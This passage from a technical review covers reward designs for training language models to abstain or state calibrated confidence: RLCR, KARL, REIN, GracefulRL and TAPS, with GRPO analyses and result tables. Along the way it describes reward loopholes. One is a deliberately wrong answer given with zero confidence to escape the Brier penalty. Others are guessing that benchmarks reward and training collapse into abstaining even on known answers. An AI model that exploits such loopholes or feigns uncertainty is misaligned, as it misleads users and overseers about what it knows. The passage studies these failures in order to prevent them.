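A similar reward works for a model that states a probability. The Brier penalty is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence *s* and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its expected value is the squared error given earlier for graded targets, *r*(1 − *r*) + (*s* − *r*)², which is lowest when *s* equals *r*, the model's true chance of being right. If that chance rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the best confidence to state rises with it.

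The penalty has a loophole when used alone, because the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. An answer that is 80% likely to be right, with 80% confidence, has an expected penalty of 0.16. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has none. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a reward for being right. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

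reward = *y* − (*s* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With honest confidence, the expected reward is *r* − *r*(1 − *r*) = *r*². The model now also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The 80% answer earns 0.64, while the deliberately wrong one still earns 0.

Damani and colleagues prove that their guarantee also holds when the squared penalty is replaced by another penalty that rewards honest confidence, if the replacement is bounded. The logarithmic penalty is unbounded. With it, an honest answer that is 50% likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19, so the deliberately wrong answer would again earn a higher reward.

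RLCR is closely related to the answer-or-abstain reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows how to build a confidence reward by adding up answer-or-abstain rewards over many thresholds. Stating 70% confidence amounts to answering at every threshold below 0.7 and abstaining at every threshold above it. If each threshold *t* gets the weight 2(1 − *t*), the totals are

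right answer: ∫ 2(1 − *t*) d*t* = 2*s* − *s*²,

wrong answer: −∫ 2*t* d*t* = −*s*²,

with both integrals running from 0 to *s*. These are exactly RLCR's rewards. A developer who uses RLCR therefore doesn't have to choose one error penalty in advance.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which ask the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but in two-thirds of the examples the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant ones. They compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness, and with a separate classifier trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

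| | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lost almost no accuracy and removed most of the overconfidence on HotpotQA, but its average calibration gap on the other datasets was still large, at 21 points. Its squared error on HotpotQA was 0.21, and a model that always stated 62.1% confidence would have scored 0.235, so much of the improvement came from getting the overall confidence level right. In a separate mathematics experiment, the classifier had the same calibration error as RLCR but was better at telling right answers from wrong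 ones, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67.

As one of three possible explanations, Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may carry over to new tasks partly because the model's confidence has to keep adapting as its answers improve during training. If so, the same changes in knowledge that make fixed labels outdated would help RLCR carry over.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

The correctness reward in the table gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This is the answer-or-abstain reward with *c* = 0, so the threshold is zero and any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

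Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the tests developers use to compare models create the same incentive. If two models know the same facts, one that guesses when unsure will score higher than one that abstains. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer could train a model with a penalty for errors and then discard it because a version that guesses scores higher.

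*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, where OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

They propose stating the penalty in the question. In the 2025 version, the model is told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. That version lists the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3. In the 2026 version, the model receives a credit of *t* for abstaining and nothing for a mistake, which leads to the same threshold. One model could then guess in a quiz and abstain where errors are more serious, whereas training with a single fixed penalty teaches the model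 only one threshold.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues tried the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a model that always abstains.

Smaller open models hardly responded to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 points. The threshold had little effect even when the prompt gave the probability that a proposed answer was right. The models were reacting to the option to abstain, which a developer who looked only at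 the abstention rate would have mistaken for caution.

Earlier attempts to train one model to follow a stated threshold had failed too. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to a detail of GRPO. After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only abstentions, in a share *ρ*, and wrong answers, each abstention ends up with a score of

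√((1 − *ρ*) / *ρ*),

whether a wrong answer costs 1 or 9. The size of the penalty affects only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and these were rare. The same applies to any GRPO training with a fixed penalty, so raising *c* may move a model's threshold less than the formula *c*/(1 + *c*) implies.

He and colleagues left out the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responded to the target, but at 0.9 its accuracy was still about nine points too low.

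Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found no consistent gain from rewarding Qwen3 14B in this way. A separate model that decided which answers to release did better. Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, it raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. The reinforcement runs used only 504 questions, so they are weak evidence against the method. But as Terven and colleagues point out, an incentive to answer when the chance of being right is above a threshold doesn't give the model an accurate estimate of that chance, and this is true of all these rewards.

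Several of these 2026 papers are by researchers at large laboratories, including Meta (TruthRL), ByteDance (He and colleagues) and OpenAI (Kalai and colleagues), but they don't show how the companies train their products. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI specifies only that a right answer is better than no answer, and no answer is better than a wrong one. Any penalty above zero for wrong answers satisfies this ranking, so the ranking doesn't determine how confident a model should be before it answers.

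### What the rewards still depend on

Fresh scoring keeps the incentive up to date on the training questions. On other questions, the model still needs some signal of whether it knows the answer, and it could learn to abstain on questions that merely look hard. But the rewards at least don't discourage it from using its knowledge. In the earlier example of 1,000 labels, 300 of which had gone stale, the stale labels would penalize a model for answering the 300 questions it had learned, while fresh scoring would reward it.

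The answers also have to be checkable. The name of a racecourse is easy to check, but a biography or a piece of advice is much harder because it can mix true claims, false ones and matters of judgement.

Mistakes by the grader shift the threshold. If it rejects a share *m* of right answers and accepts a share *f* of wrong ones, the model learns from an apparent correctness rate of

*r*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *r*)*f*.

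With *c* = 1, a model that is right 80% of the time will learn to abstain if the grader rejects 40% of its right answers, because its apparent accuracy is then 48%. A model that is right 40% of the time will learn to guess if the grader accepts 20% of its wrong answers, which raises its apparent accuracy to 52%. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right.

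The reward can adapt the model's answers to changes in its knowledge only while scoring continues. If a developer later fine-tunes the model on new documents without scoring, no reward teaches it to start answering questions whose answers it has just learned. The developer has to mix scored questions into the later training or run the reinforcement stage again. Neither requires new labels, since the answer key is still valid, but a customer who fine-tunes the model may not have an answer key.

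### Reward models can go stale too

When there is no answer key, developers often score replies with a reward model trained on judgements made by people or programs. They usually train it on replies from an earlier checkpoint, then keep it fixed while the main model learns.

A reward model that can't check a fact has to judge an answer by how often similar answers were right in its own training data. If that rate was *r*₀, the score it learns to give for answering will be close to

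(1 + *c*)*r*₀ − *c*,

where the correct value uses the current rate *r*. In the example with *c* = 1, it would still score answering at −0.6 after the model's correctness rate had risen to 0.8 and the true value to +0.6. The main model would then learn to withhold an answer it knows, just as it would from a stale label. For facts the model has forgotten, the same reward model would encourage confident errors. And because it scores every question, its outdated judgements can reach questions that nobody ever labelled.

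The problem is smaller if the reward model can recognise the right answer itself, because its score then doesn't have to rely on the old rate. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, a reward model worked better when its training samples came from the base model instead of GPT-3.5, which suggests that the match between the reward model and the main model matters. But samples from the base model become less representative as reinforcement learning changes the main model. To keep the reward model current, the developer has to refresh its labels, by collecting new replies from the latest checkpoint and having them judged, and then train it again.

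## Why reward training can end in constant abstention, and the repairs

Scoring fresh answers rewards the model for answering when its chance of being right is above the threshold and for abstaining otherwise. But in some runs the model ends up abstaining on nearly every question, including ones it would get right 19 times out of 20. This is the same false doubt that stale labels can cause, even though these runs contain no stale labels.

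### How a group of replies becomes a training signal

Most of these experiments use GRPO, which gives each reply in a group an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the model answers a hard question wrongly six times, with a reward of −1 each, and abstains twice, with a reward of 0 each, the average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each abstention then gets an advantage of +1.73, and each error gets −0.58.

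Now suppose abstaining earns −0.9, almost as bad as an error. The average falls to −0.975 and the standard deviation to 0.043, but the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. The push towards abstaining disappears only when abstaining earns exactly −1, because all eight rewards are then equal.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same jump experimentally in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B several times with TruthRL's reward, changing only the reward for abstaining. At −1, the models answered nearly every question. At −0.9, the share they answered dropped abruptly on all three question sets, and raising the reward further made little difference. In theory, raising it from −0.5 to +0.5 moves the threshold for answering from a 25% chance of being right to a 75% chance. But the share of questions answered fell only from 52%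 to 47% on Natural Questions and from 74% to 73% on TriviaQA. On PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, it rose from 19% to 23%.

As He and colleagues found, the size of the reward for abstaining matters only when a group contains right answers, errors and abstentions. With five errors, two abstentions and one right answer, each abstention gets an advantage of +0.71 if its reward is 0, but −0.27 if its reward is −0.9. But *KARL* sorted groups of eight replies from two models and found that most of the groups that affect how often a model abstains contained only errors and abstentions.

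When the model abstains in all eight replies to a question, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, whatever the reward for abstaining. A model that abstains 99.9% of the time will attempt an answer in only about one of every 125 groups. In *KARL*'s tests of the fixed three-way reward on Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers dropped early in training at all three batch sizes (the number of questions per training step). At the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

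### How hard questions silence easy ones

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, based on the KL divergence, and might expect it to pull the model back. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that this pull can fade along with the reward's. Let *a* be the probability of abstaining, *v* the log-odds of answering, *v*₀ their starting value and β the strength of the penalty. With an error penalty of *c* and a correctness rate of *r*, the push towards answering is

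*a*(1 − *a*) × [(1 + *c*)*r* − *c* − β(*v* − *v*₀)].

The factor *a*(1 − *a*), which weakened the reward, also multiplies the penalty's pull. Suppose a model starts out answering 99% of the time and β is 0.01. When it answers only half the time, the penalty pulls it back with a strength of 0.0115. When it answers 0.1% of the time, the pull is only 0.0001, although the model has moved much further from its starting point.

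The reward favours answering questions the model usually gets right, so the collapse into constant abstention must start elsewhere. Che and colleagues attribute it to the hard questions. The same weights decide whether to answer every question, so training the model to abstain on hard questions also makes it abstain on easy ones. If each question had its own setting, the model could learn the right rule for nearly all of them under a weak penalty. The collapse also requires that answering everything loses points on average, and that the model abstains by choosing a reply, not through a separate confidence score.

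While this happens, the average reward rises towards zero because the model makes fewer errors. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions. They restricted the first token of each reply to two options, one that began an answer and one that refused. In all three runs, the median probability of answering on 500 easy questions kept out of training fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When made to answer, the model still got 94–97% right. Rewards computed on fresh replies thus caused behaviour that meets the behavioural test for feigned uncertainty.

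In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered, with a median of 1.0 but an average of only 0.65.

That experiment was designed to produce collapse, however, and other runs with a fixed reward have stopped well short of constant abstention. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave more wrong answers than right ones on Natural Questions, so answering everything would have lost points. In *KARL*'s main comparison, it still answered 46% of the questions after training. Zhang and colleagues' models also ended up abstaining on only some questions. These models may separate hard questions from easy ones better than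 the simple decision rule in the theory does. Che and colleagues also note that they haven't tested refusals that the model words freely.

The collapse can happen without dividing by the standard deviation, since RLOO, the training method in this experiment, doesn't do it. But the division causes another problem when the model rarely answers. A group of eight responses then usually contains at most one attempt, which gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9. The model therefore learns to answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, even if the developer chose a penalty of 9 to set the threshold at 90%.

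Some developers discard groups in which every reply has the same reward and sample more questions instead. According to Che and colleagues, this can't prevent the collapse, because each sampled reply still pushes the model, on average, as far in the same direction as it would without discarding. Each training step also needs more samples.

### KARL's two stages

*KARL*, published by researchers at Tsinghua University in April 2026, estimates the knowledge boundary from the replies that training already samples. If at least one of the eight replies is right, the question counts as known, and otherwise as unknown. The reward depends on the result:

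| | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known question | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unknown question | cannot occur | +1 | −1 |

On its own, this reward would still favour abstaining in every group that contains only errors and abstentions. For the first half of training, KARL therefore scores half the questions with a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. On those questions, a group without a right answer gives no signal, so it can't push the model towards abstaining. The other half use the boundary reward, which keeps some abstentions in the samples. KARL then uses the boundary reward on all questions for the rest of training.

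The researchers trained on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results on separate questions from the same set, in per cent, were these:

| | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| *R-Tuning* | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
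| KARL, first stage only | 50.6 | 18.0 | 31.4 |
| KARL, boundary reward only | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 |

KARL gave more right answers than the starting model and far fewer wrong ones. The paper's claim that KARL reduces hallucination while maintaining accuracy rests on this comparison, but the starting model is a lenient baseline. Training the same model with a reward only for right answers brought it to 56.3% right, 13.6 points more than KARL. On TriviaQA, which wasn't in the training data, KARL gave fewer right answers than the starting model, 67.9% compared with 71.6%.

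KARL gave 7.8 points more right answers than the fixed three-way reward and 5.2 points more wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the fixed reward is better if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. KARL got 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong, a net score of 2.1 points, while the fixed reward got 11.9% right and 5.1% wrong, a net score of 6.8. The paper's own combined score ranks KARL higher for both models because it penalizes abstention more heavily.

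In the last row of the table, KARL's results without the first stage are close to those of the fixed reward, which suggests that the boundary estimate contributes little by itself. The paper doesn't include a run that uses the first stage and then the fixed reward, so it doesn't show whether the boundary estimate adds anything to the two-stage schedule.

KARL also needs some of the training samples to be abstentions. When the first stage used only the simpler reward, the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. The final model never abstained and got 44.5% of the questions wrong. Training on questions that Llama already got right about 90% of the time had a similar effect. Almost every training group contained a right answer, so the model abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions.

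UCPO, another repair that Zhang and colleagues tested, ignores every group that doesn't contain both a right and a wrong answer. This removes the push toward abstaining that comes from groups of only errors and abstentions, but a model could also learn from those groups to abstain on questions it never gets right. On PopQA, Qwen 2.5 7B trained with UCPO answered 37% of the questions and got 61% of those wrong. With the fixed reward, it answered 20% and got 29% of those wrong.

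### When one right answer counts as knowing

KARL's rule for a known question is very lenient. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time. The chance that eight attempts include at least one right answer is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57.

The rule would therefore penalise abstaining 57% of the time, even though the model is wrong nine times in ten. This calculation isn't in the paper, and it slightly overstates the problem because KARL samples eight replies in total. If one is an abstention, at most seven can be attempts, and the figure falls to at most 52%.

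The same reasoning gives the threshold at which answering starts to pay. An attempt earns 2*r* − 1 on average. An abstention earns +1 if none of the other seven replies is right and −1 otherwise, so abstaining has the higher expected reward only if

[1 − (1 − *a*)*r*]⁷ > *r*.

When the model rarely abstains, answering pays above a correctness rate of about 0.20. If it abstains half the time, the threshold is about 0.31, and if it abstains 90% of the time, about 0.63. With the fixed three-way reward, the threshold is always 0.5. KARL's reward thus encourages guessing while abstention is rare and discourages answering once abstention is common. In the second case, the model hides its own knowledge from the test, as in the self-confirming loop that can affect refreshed labels. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the strength of these pushes, so the thresholds are only approximate.)

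The threshold also depends on how many replies the developer samples. With a model that rarely abstains, it would be about 0.32 for groups of four and 0.13 for groups of 16. *KARL* reports abstention rates of 56.8% for groups of four, 40.6% for groups of eight and 42.2% for groups of 16. So group size has some of the predicted effect, but it isn't the only influence.

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) uses the same one-right-answer rule with groups of 16 attempts. If each attempt had a 10% chance of being correct, at least one of the other 15 would be correct 79% of the time. When one is, REIN's abstention reward gives −1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so this part of the reward favours a wrong guess over admitting doubt. A separate reward for correct answers further encourages the model to try.

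REIN also has the model write a short judgement of its own reasoning before it gives a final answer. The model earns +1 if it correctly judges whether its draft answer was right and −1 if it doesn't. Early in training, the prompt includes the option to reply "I don't know". Later prompts omit this option, so the model has to learn to use it on its own.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Adding the abstention reward cut wrong answers from 15.2% to 9.2% and barely changed right answers, which went from 84.6% to 84.3%. Adding the judgements then raised right answers to 85.0% and changed the rate of wrong answers little. The model could already solve most of these problems, so few groups would have contained only errors and abstentions. This makes GSM8K an easy test of whether a method avoids collapse.

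Huang and colleagues checked the abstentions against a much larger sample of 64 attempts per question. Across four test sets, 78–83% of the abstentions were on questions that the model never got right, and the model abstained on 66–73% of all such questions. This is a strict test of abstention, because a question counts as one the model should have answered even if only one of the 64 attempts was right. The test is informative only if the model had to answer every time, since abstentions would have hidden which questions it could answer.

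### Giving rare successes more weight

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, published in October, change the quantity that training maximises. They consider any safe fallback, of which abstaining is one example. If a right answer earns 1, a fallback earns *b* and an error earns 0, ordinary training maximises the expected reward. Their method, GracefulRL, maximises

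(1 − *b*) × log P(right) + *b* × log(1 − P(wrong)).

Because of the logarithm, raising the chance of a right answer from 0.1% to 0.2% improves the first term as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. The incentive to answer therefore stays strong even when the model almost always abstains, which is when the incentive from ordinary reward training vanishes.

The first test was a maze in which a small network could head for a distant goal or a nearby safe square. With *b* at 0.4, both GRPO and RLOO soon went to the safe square every time. RLOO was also very sensitive to *b*. At 0.1 the network stopped using the safe square, at 0.2 it learned something useful but soon stopped improving, and at 0.3 or more it collapsed. GracefulRL reached the goal more often and with fewer errors than the other methods tested.

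On mathematics problems with *b* at 0.4, RLOO again trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to abstain on everything. GracefulRL's model got 21% of the training problems right and abstained on 58%. In another experiment, the researchers trained one model at five values of *b*, each with its own sentence in the prompt about how cautious to be. On problems from the AIME, a difficult school competition, switching from the boldest sentence to the most cautious cut a 4-billion-parameter model's errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered its right answers by only 3.1 points. Changing the prompt had a much smaller effect in earlier attempts.

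The new objective has two weaknesses that follow from its formula. First, training has to estimate it from samples. If every reply in a group is a fallback, Arora and colleagues' algorithm gives them all the same weight and subtracts the average, so every weight becomes zero. GracefulRL makes a complete collapse less likely because any right answer sampled has a large effect, but it can't recover from a collapse without sampling an attempt to answer.

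The objective also rewards some guessing. For a question with a correctness rate *r* below *b*, the objective is highest when the model answers a fraction (1 − *b*)/(1 − *r*) of the time. With *b* at 0.4 and *r* at 0.1, that is 67% of the time, whereas the ordinary reward is highest when the model always abstains. Sampling weakens this effect, because a group without a right answer contributes nothing to the first term. Even so, *b* may not be the clean threshold that it would be under the ordinary reward.

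### Answering every question during training

Che and colleagues propose to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and also produces a confidence score, and the developer applies a threshold only when people use the model. No choice to abstain can then become so common that the training signal fades. With *y* for the result and *s* for the confidence, as in Damani and colleagues' RLCR, the reward is

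α*y* + 1 − (*s* − *y*)².

RLCR is the case α = 1, up to a constant. For a small rise in the correctness rate, the expected reward rises by α − 1 + 2*s* times as much, where *s* is the model's confidence. If α is 1 and the model has zero confidence in its answer, improving its accuracy on that question earns no extra reward at first. Che and colleagues therefore recommend an α above 1, and used 2.

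During training on the same mixture that had caused the collapse, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's share of questions above the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, the share ended at 98% and accuracy at 94%. A simple classifier estimated confidence from the model's internal activity, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could state its confidence in words equally well.

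On the mathematics problems, however, Arora and colleagues found that GracefulRL gave more right answers than RLCR for the same share of errors. RLCR abstained when its stated confidence fell below a threshold. They also point out that a confidence attached to the final answer is of little use in tasks with many irreversible steps. In the game Minesweeper, where the fallback was to stop taking risks, GracefulRL raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0%. A developer who only needs short factual answers can avoid constant abstention more simply by training the model to answer every time.

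### Questions that change during training

These methods differ in how soon they would detect that a model has learned something. Suppose a model learns a fact from other training data and would now answer a question about it correctly 80% of the time when it tries, but still abstains 95% of the time. Only about a third of its groups of eight responses will contain an attempt, and 28% will contain a right answer. The fixed reward, KARL, REIN and GracefulRL all depend on those attempts to detect the change. A method that makes the model answer every time would detect it as soon as the question came up again.

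*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses forced attempts to train models to search the web only when necessary. At every step, the method samples some answers with search and some without it, and counts a question as within the model's knowledge if any answer without search is right. The same approach could help with abstention by forbidding the model to abstain in a few replies from each group.

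In their results, the boundary also moves during training. Between the first 40 steps and steps 201–240, the share of questions that Qwen 2.5 7B failed both with and without search fell by 5.8 percentage points, and the share it could answer either way rose by 4.2 points. These are net changes, so they don't show how many questions switched in each direction.

Chen and colleagues also compared these fresh estimates with fixed ones. The fixed version took its training examples from a single checkpoint that had already finished reinforcement learning. Its average accuracy was lower in all four comparisons, but only by 0.5 to 1.0 points. Stale labels usually describe a less capable model than the one in training, but these fixed estimates described a more capable one. The result slightly supports keeping the estimates current, and suggests that fixed estimates do little harm in this setting.

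The main experiments in these six papers don't measure how often a model abstains on questions it learned or forgot during training. Chen and colleagues come closest, because they followed individual questions from step 20 to step 240 of ordinary GRPO training, but they tracked needless searches and lost answers, not abstentions. *KARL* describes its reward as following an evolving boundary, but it makes only one pass through its training data. It therefore estimates the boundary only once for each question and can't track how it changes. Zhang and colleagues made eight passes. Researchers could use the replies already sampled in a run like that to find newly learned questions, which went from no right answers to several, and check whether the model had stopped abstaining on them.

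## Measuring confidence when the model answers

The methods so far train the model to decide whether to answer. In selective answering, the developer instead lets the model answer every question, computes a confidence score for each answer, and shows the answer only if the score is above a cut-off. Otherwise the user sees "I'm not sure".

Selective answering avoids much of the bootstrapping problem because measuring confidence doesn't change the answering model's weights. Later training can still make the confidence score inaccurate, but the model hasn't been trained to deny knowing a fact, so the developer only has to fix the score. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) kept answering and measuring confidence separate in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, and warned that combining them in one model would be hard because "the correctness labels evolve during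 training".

### Agreement between samples

Self-consistency measures confidence by the agreement between repeated samples and requires no training. If eight of ten answers to the Breeders' Cup question name Churchill Downs and two name Santa Anita, the confidence in Churchill Downs is 0.8. A common variant, semantic entropy, groups matching answers and applies the entropy formula from the discussion of unlearning to all the groups' shares. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree, 0.50 for the eight-two split and 2.30 when all ten differ, so lower entropy means more confidence.

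If the model learns the answer during an update, its samples start to agree, and the developer doesn't need to revise any labels. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that training-free methods suit rapidly changing model versions.

The cut-off can still go out of date. If answers with 80% agreement were right 80% of the time before an update but only 60% after it, the old cut-off will let through more errors than the developer intended. Other training-free signals can change even more. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that a high probability for the answer's tokens predicted right answers when Qwen3 8B's reasoning was off, but wrong answers when the same weights were used with reasoning on.

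### A probe of internal activity

To build a probe, the developer asks the model questions with known answers, marks its replies, and records its internal activity *h* at the last token of each reply. A logistic regression then learns weights *w* and an offset *b* that turn this activity into a probability of being right:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)).

This adds almost no computation per answer, but the weights are fitted to the internal activity of one checkpoint, and further training can change how that activity represents information.

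Most evidence on how well probes keep working after a model is updated comes from probes that detect harmful requests rather than wrong answers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to later models built from each. The probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set.

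The cut-off is less robust to model updates. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probe cut-offs that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. Resetting the cut-off on stored harmless prompts restored the intended rate.

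A probe for wrong answers needs more upkeep than one for harmful prompts. A harmless prompt is still harmless after an update, but the model may now answer the Breeders' Cup question differently, so the developer has to collect new answers and mark them against the old key. A probe for wrong answers may also transfer less well to a new model. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between six different models. Probes that detected properties of the prompt kept at least 94% of their above-chance AUC, while those that predicted whether the model would change its answer to agree with the user kept about 75%. Alpman and Altun usually prefer retraining the probe on the new model, which is inexpensive if the developer still has the labelled texts.

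Probes can also fail on new subject matter even without an update. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes fitted to one set of questions and tested on others did worse on average than a simple majority guess in Gemma and Qwen. In Llama, they kept 81% of their advantage over that guess.

### A separate scorer

A scorer is a second model, or an adapter on the first, that reads a question and a proposed answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. Kapoor and colleagues trained adapters to do this and found that 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as 20,000. A scorer built on Mistral 7B judged Llama 2 7B's answers better than one built on Llama 2 7B itself, so a scorer can remain useful after the answering model changes.

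The scorer's training labels also stay correct as the answering model changes, like those of Wang and colleagues' confidence adapters. But a scorer may also learn which questions the old model tended to get wrong. In one control, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones and kept the original labels, so only the questions could help predict the labels. The resulting scorer still did about as well as a probe, though much worse than a scorer trained on the real answers. What it learned about which questions are difficult will go out of date as the answering model improves.

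### Training for accuracy, then filtering

Zhang and colleagues compared selective answering with training a model to abstain. They measured coverage, the share of questions answered, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the filter's cut-off until both methods answered the same number of questions. The errors that remain are then

wrong answers shown = initial wrong answers − net corrections − initial wrong answers withheld.

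For Qwen 2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the reported percentages imply that the starting model got about 398 of every 1,000 questions wrong. TruthRL and a semantic-entropy filter each withheld 273 answers. Of these, 237 of the filter's and 235 of TruthRL's were wrong. But TruthRL's training had also corrected a net 45 answers, so it gave 118 wrong answers, compared with the filter's 161. Across three models and three question sets, TruthRL did better because it answered more questions correctly, and it was no better than the filter at choosing which answers to withhold.

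This suggested a two-stage method, which they call TAPS (*Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select*). Reinforcement learning first gives the model +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The developer then filters the trained model's answers using semantic entropy or a newly fitted probe. Zhang and colleagues tested TAPS on Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B with Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. The average shares of wrong answers, in per cent, were these, with every method in a row answering the same number of questions:

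| Trained method | Its own risk | Probe on the starting model | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R-Tuning* | 29.0 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.5 | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 22.6 |

Filtering the starting model was enough to beat R-Tuning and UCPO. Across three settings of TruthRL's abstention reward, TAPS with a probe had 1.5 points less risk than TruthRL on average and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. But the whole advantage came from Qwen3 8B, the only reasoning model, where the difference was 5 points. On the other two models, TAPS was 0.3 points worse. It is therefore fairer to say that TAPS matches TruthRL. TAPS also lets the developer change coverage by moving the cut-off, whereas changing TruthRL's abstention reward hardly affected coverage.

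Accuracy training also shows why a developer should recheck the confidence signal after an update. It raised accuracy by 2.4–5.9 points in every setting, but often made semantic entropy less informative for Llama. Probes fitted again after training held up better. By contrast, *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) found that after fine-tuning only a small number of weights, detectors that need no training improved almost everywhere. Linear probes improved on TriviaQA but got worse on Natural Questions, so neither kind of signal is reliably the safer choice.

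In the TAPS experiments, Zhang and colleagues set each cut-off by ranking the test answers, which a developer can't do for questions that users haven't asked yet. They also fitted the probe on questions the model had already trained on, which could make the probe's probabilities too high for new questions.

### Choosing a cut-off in advance

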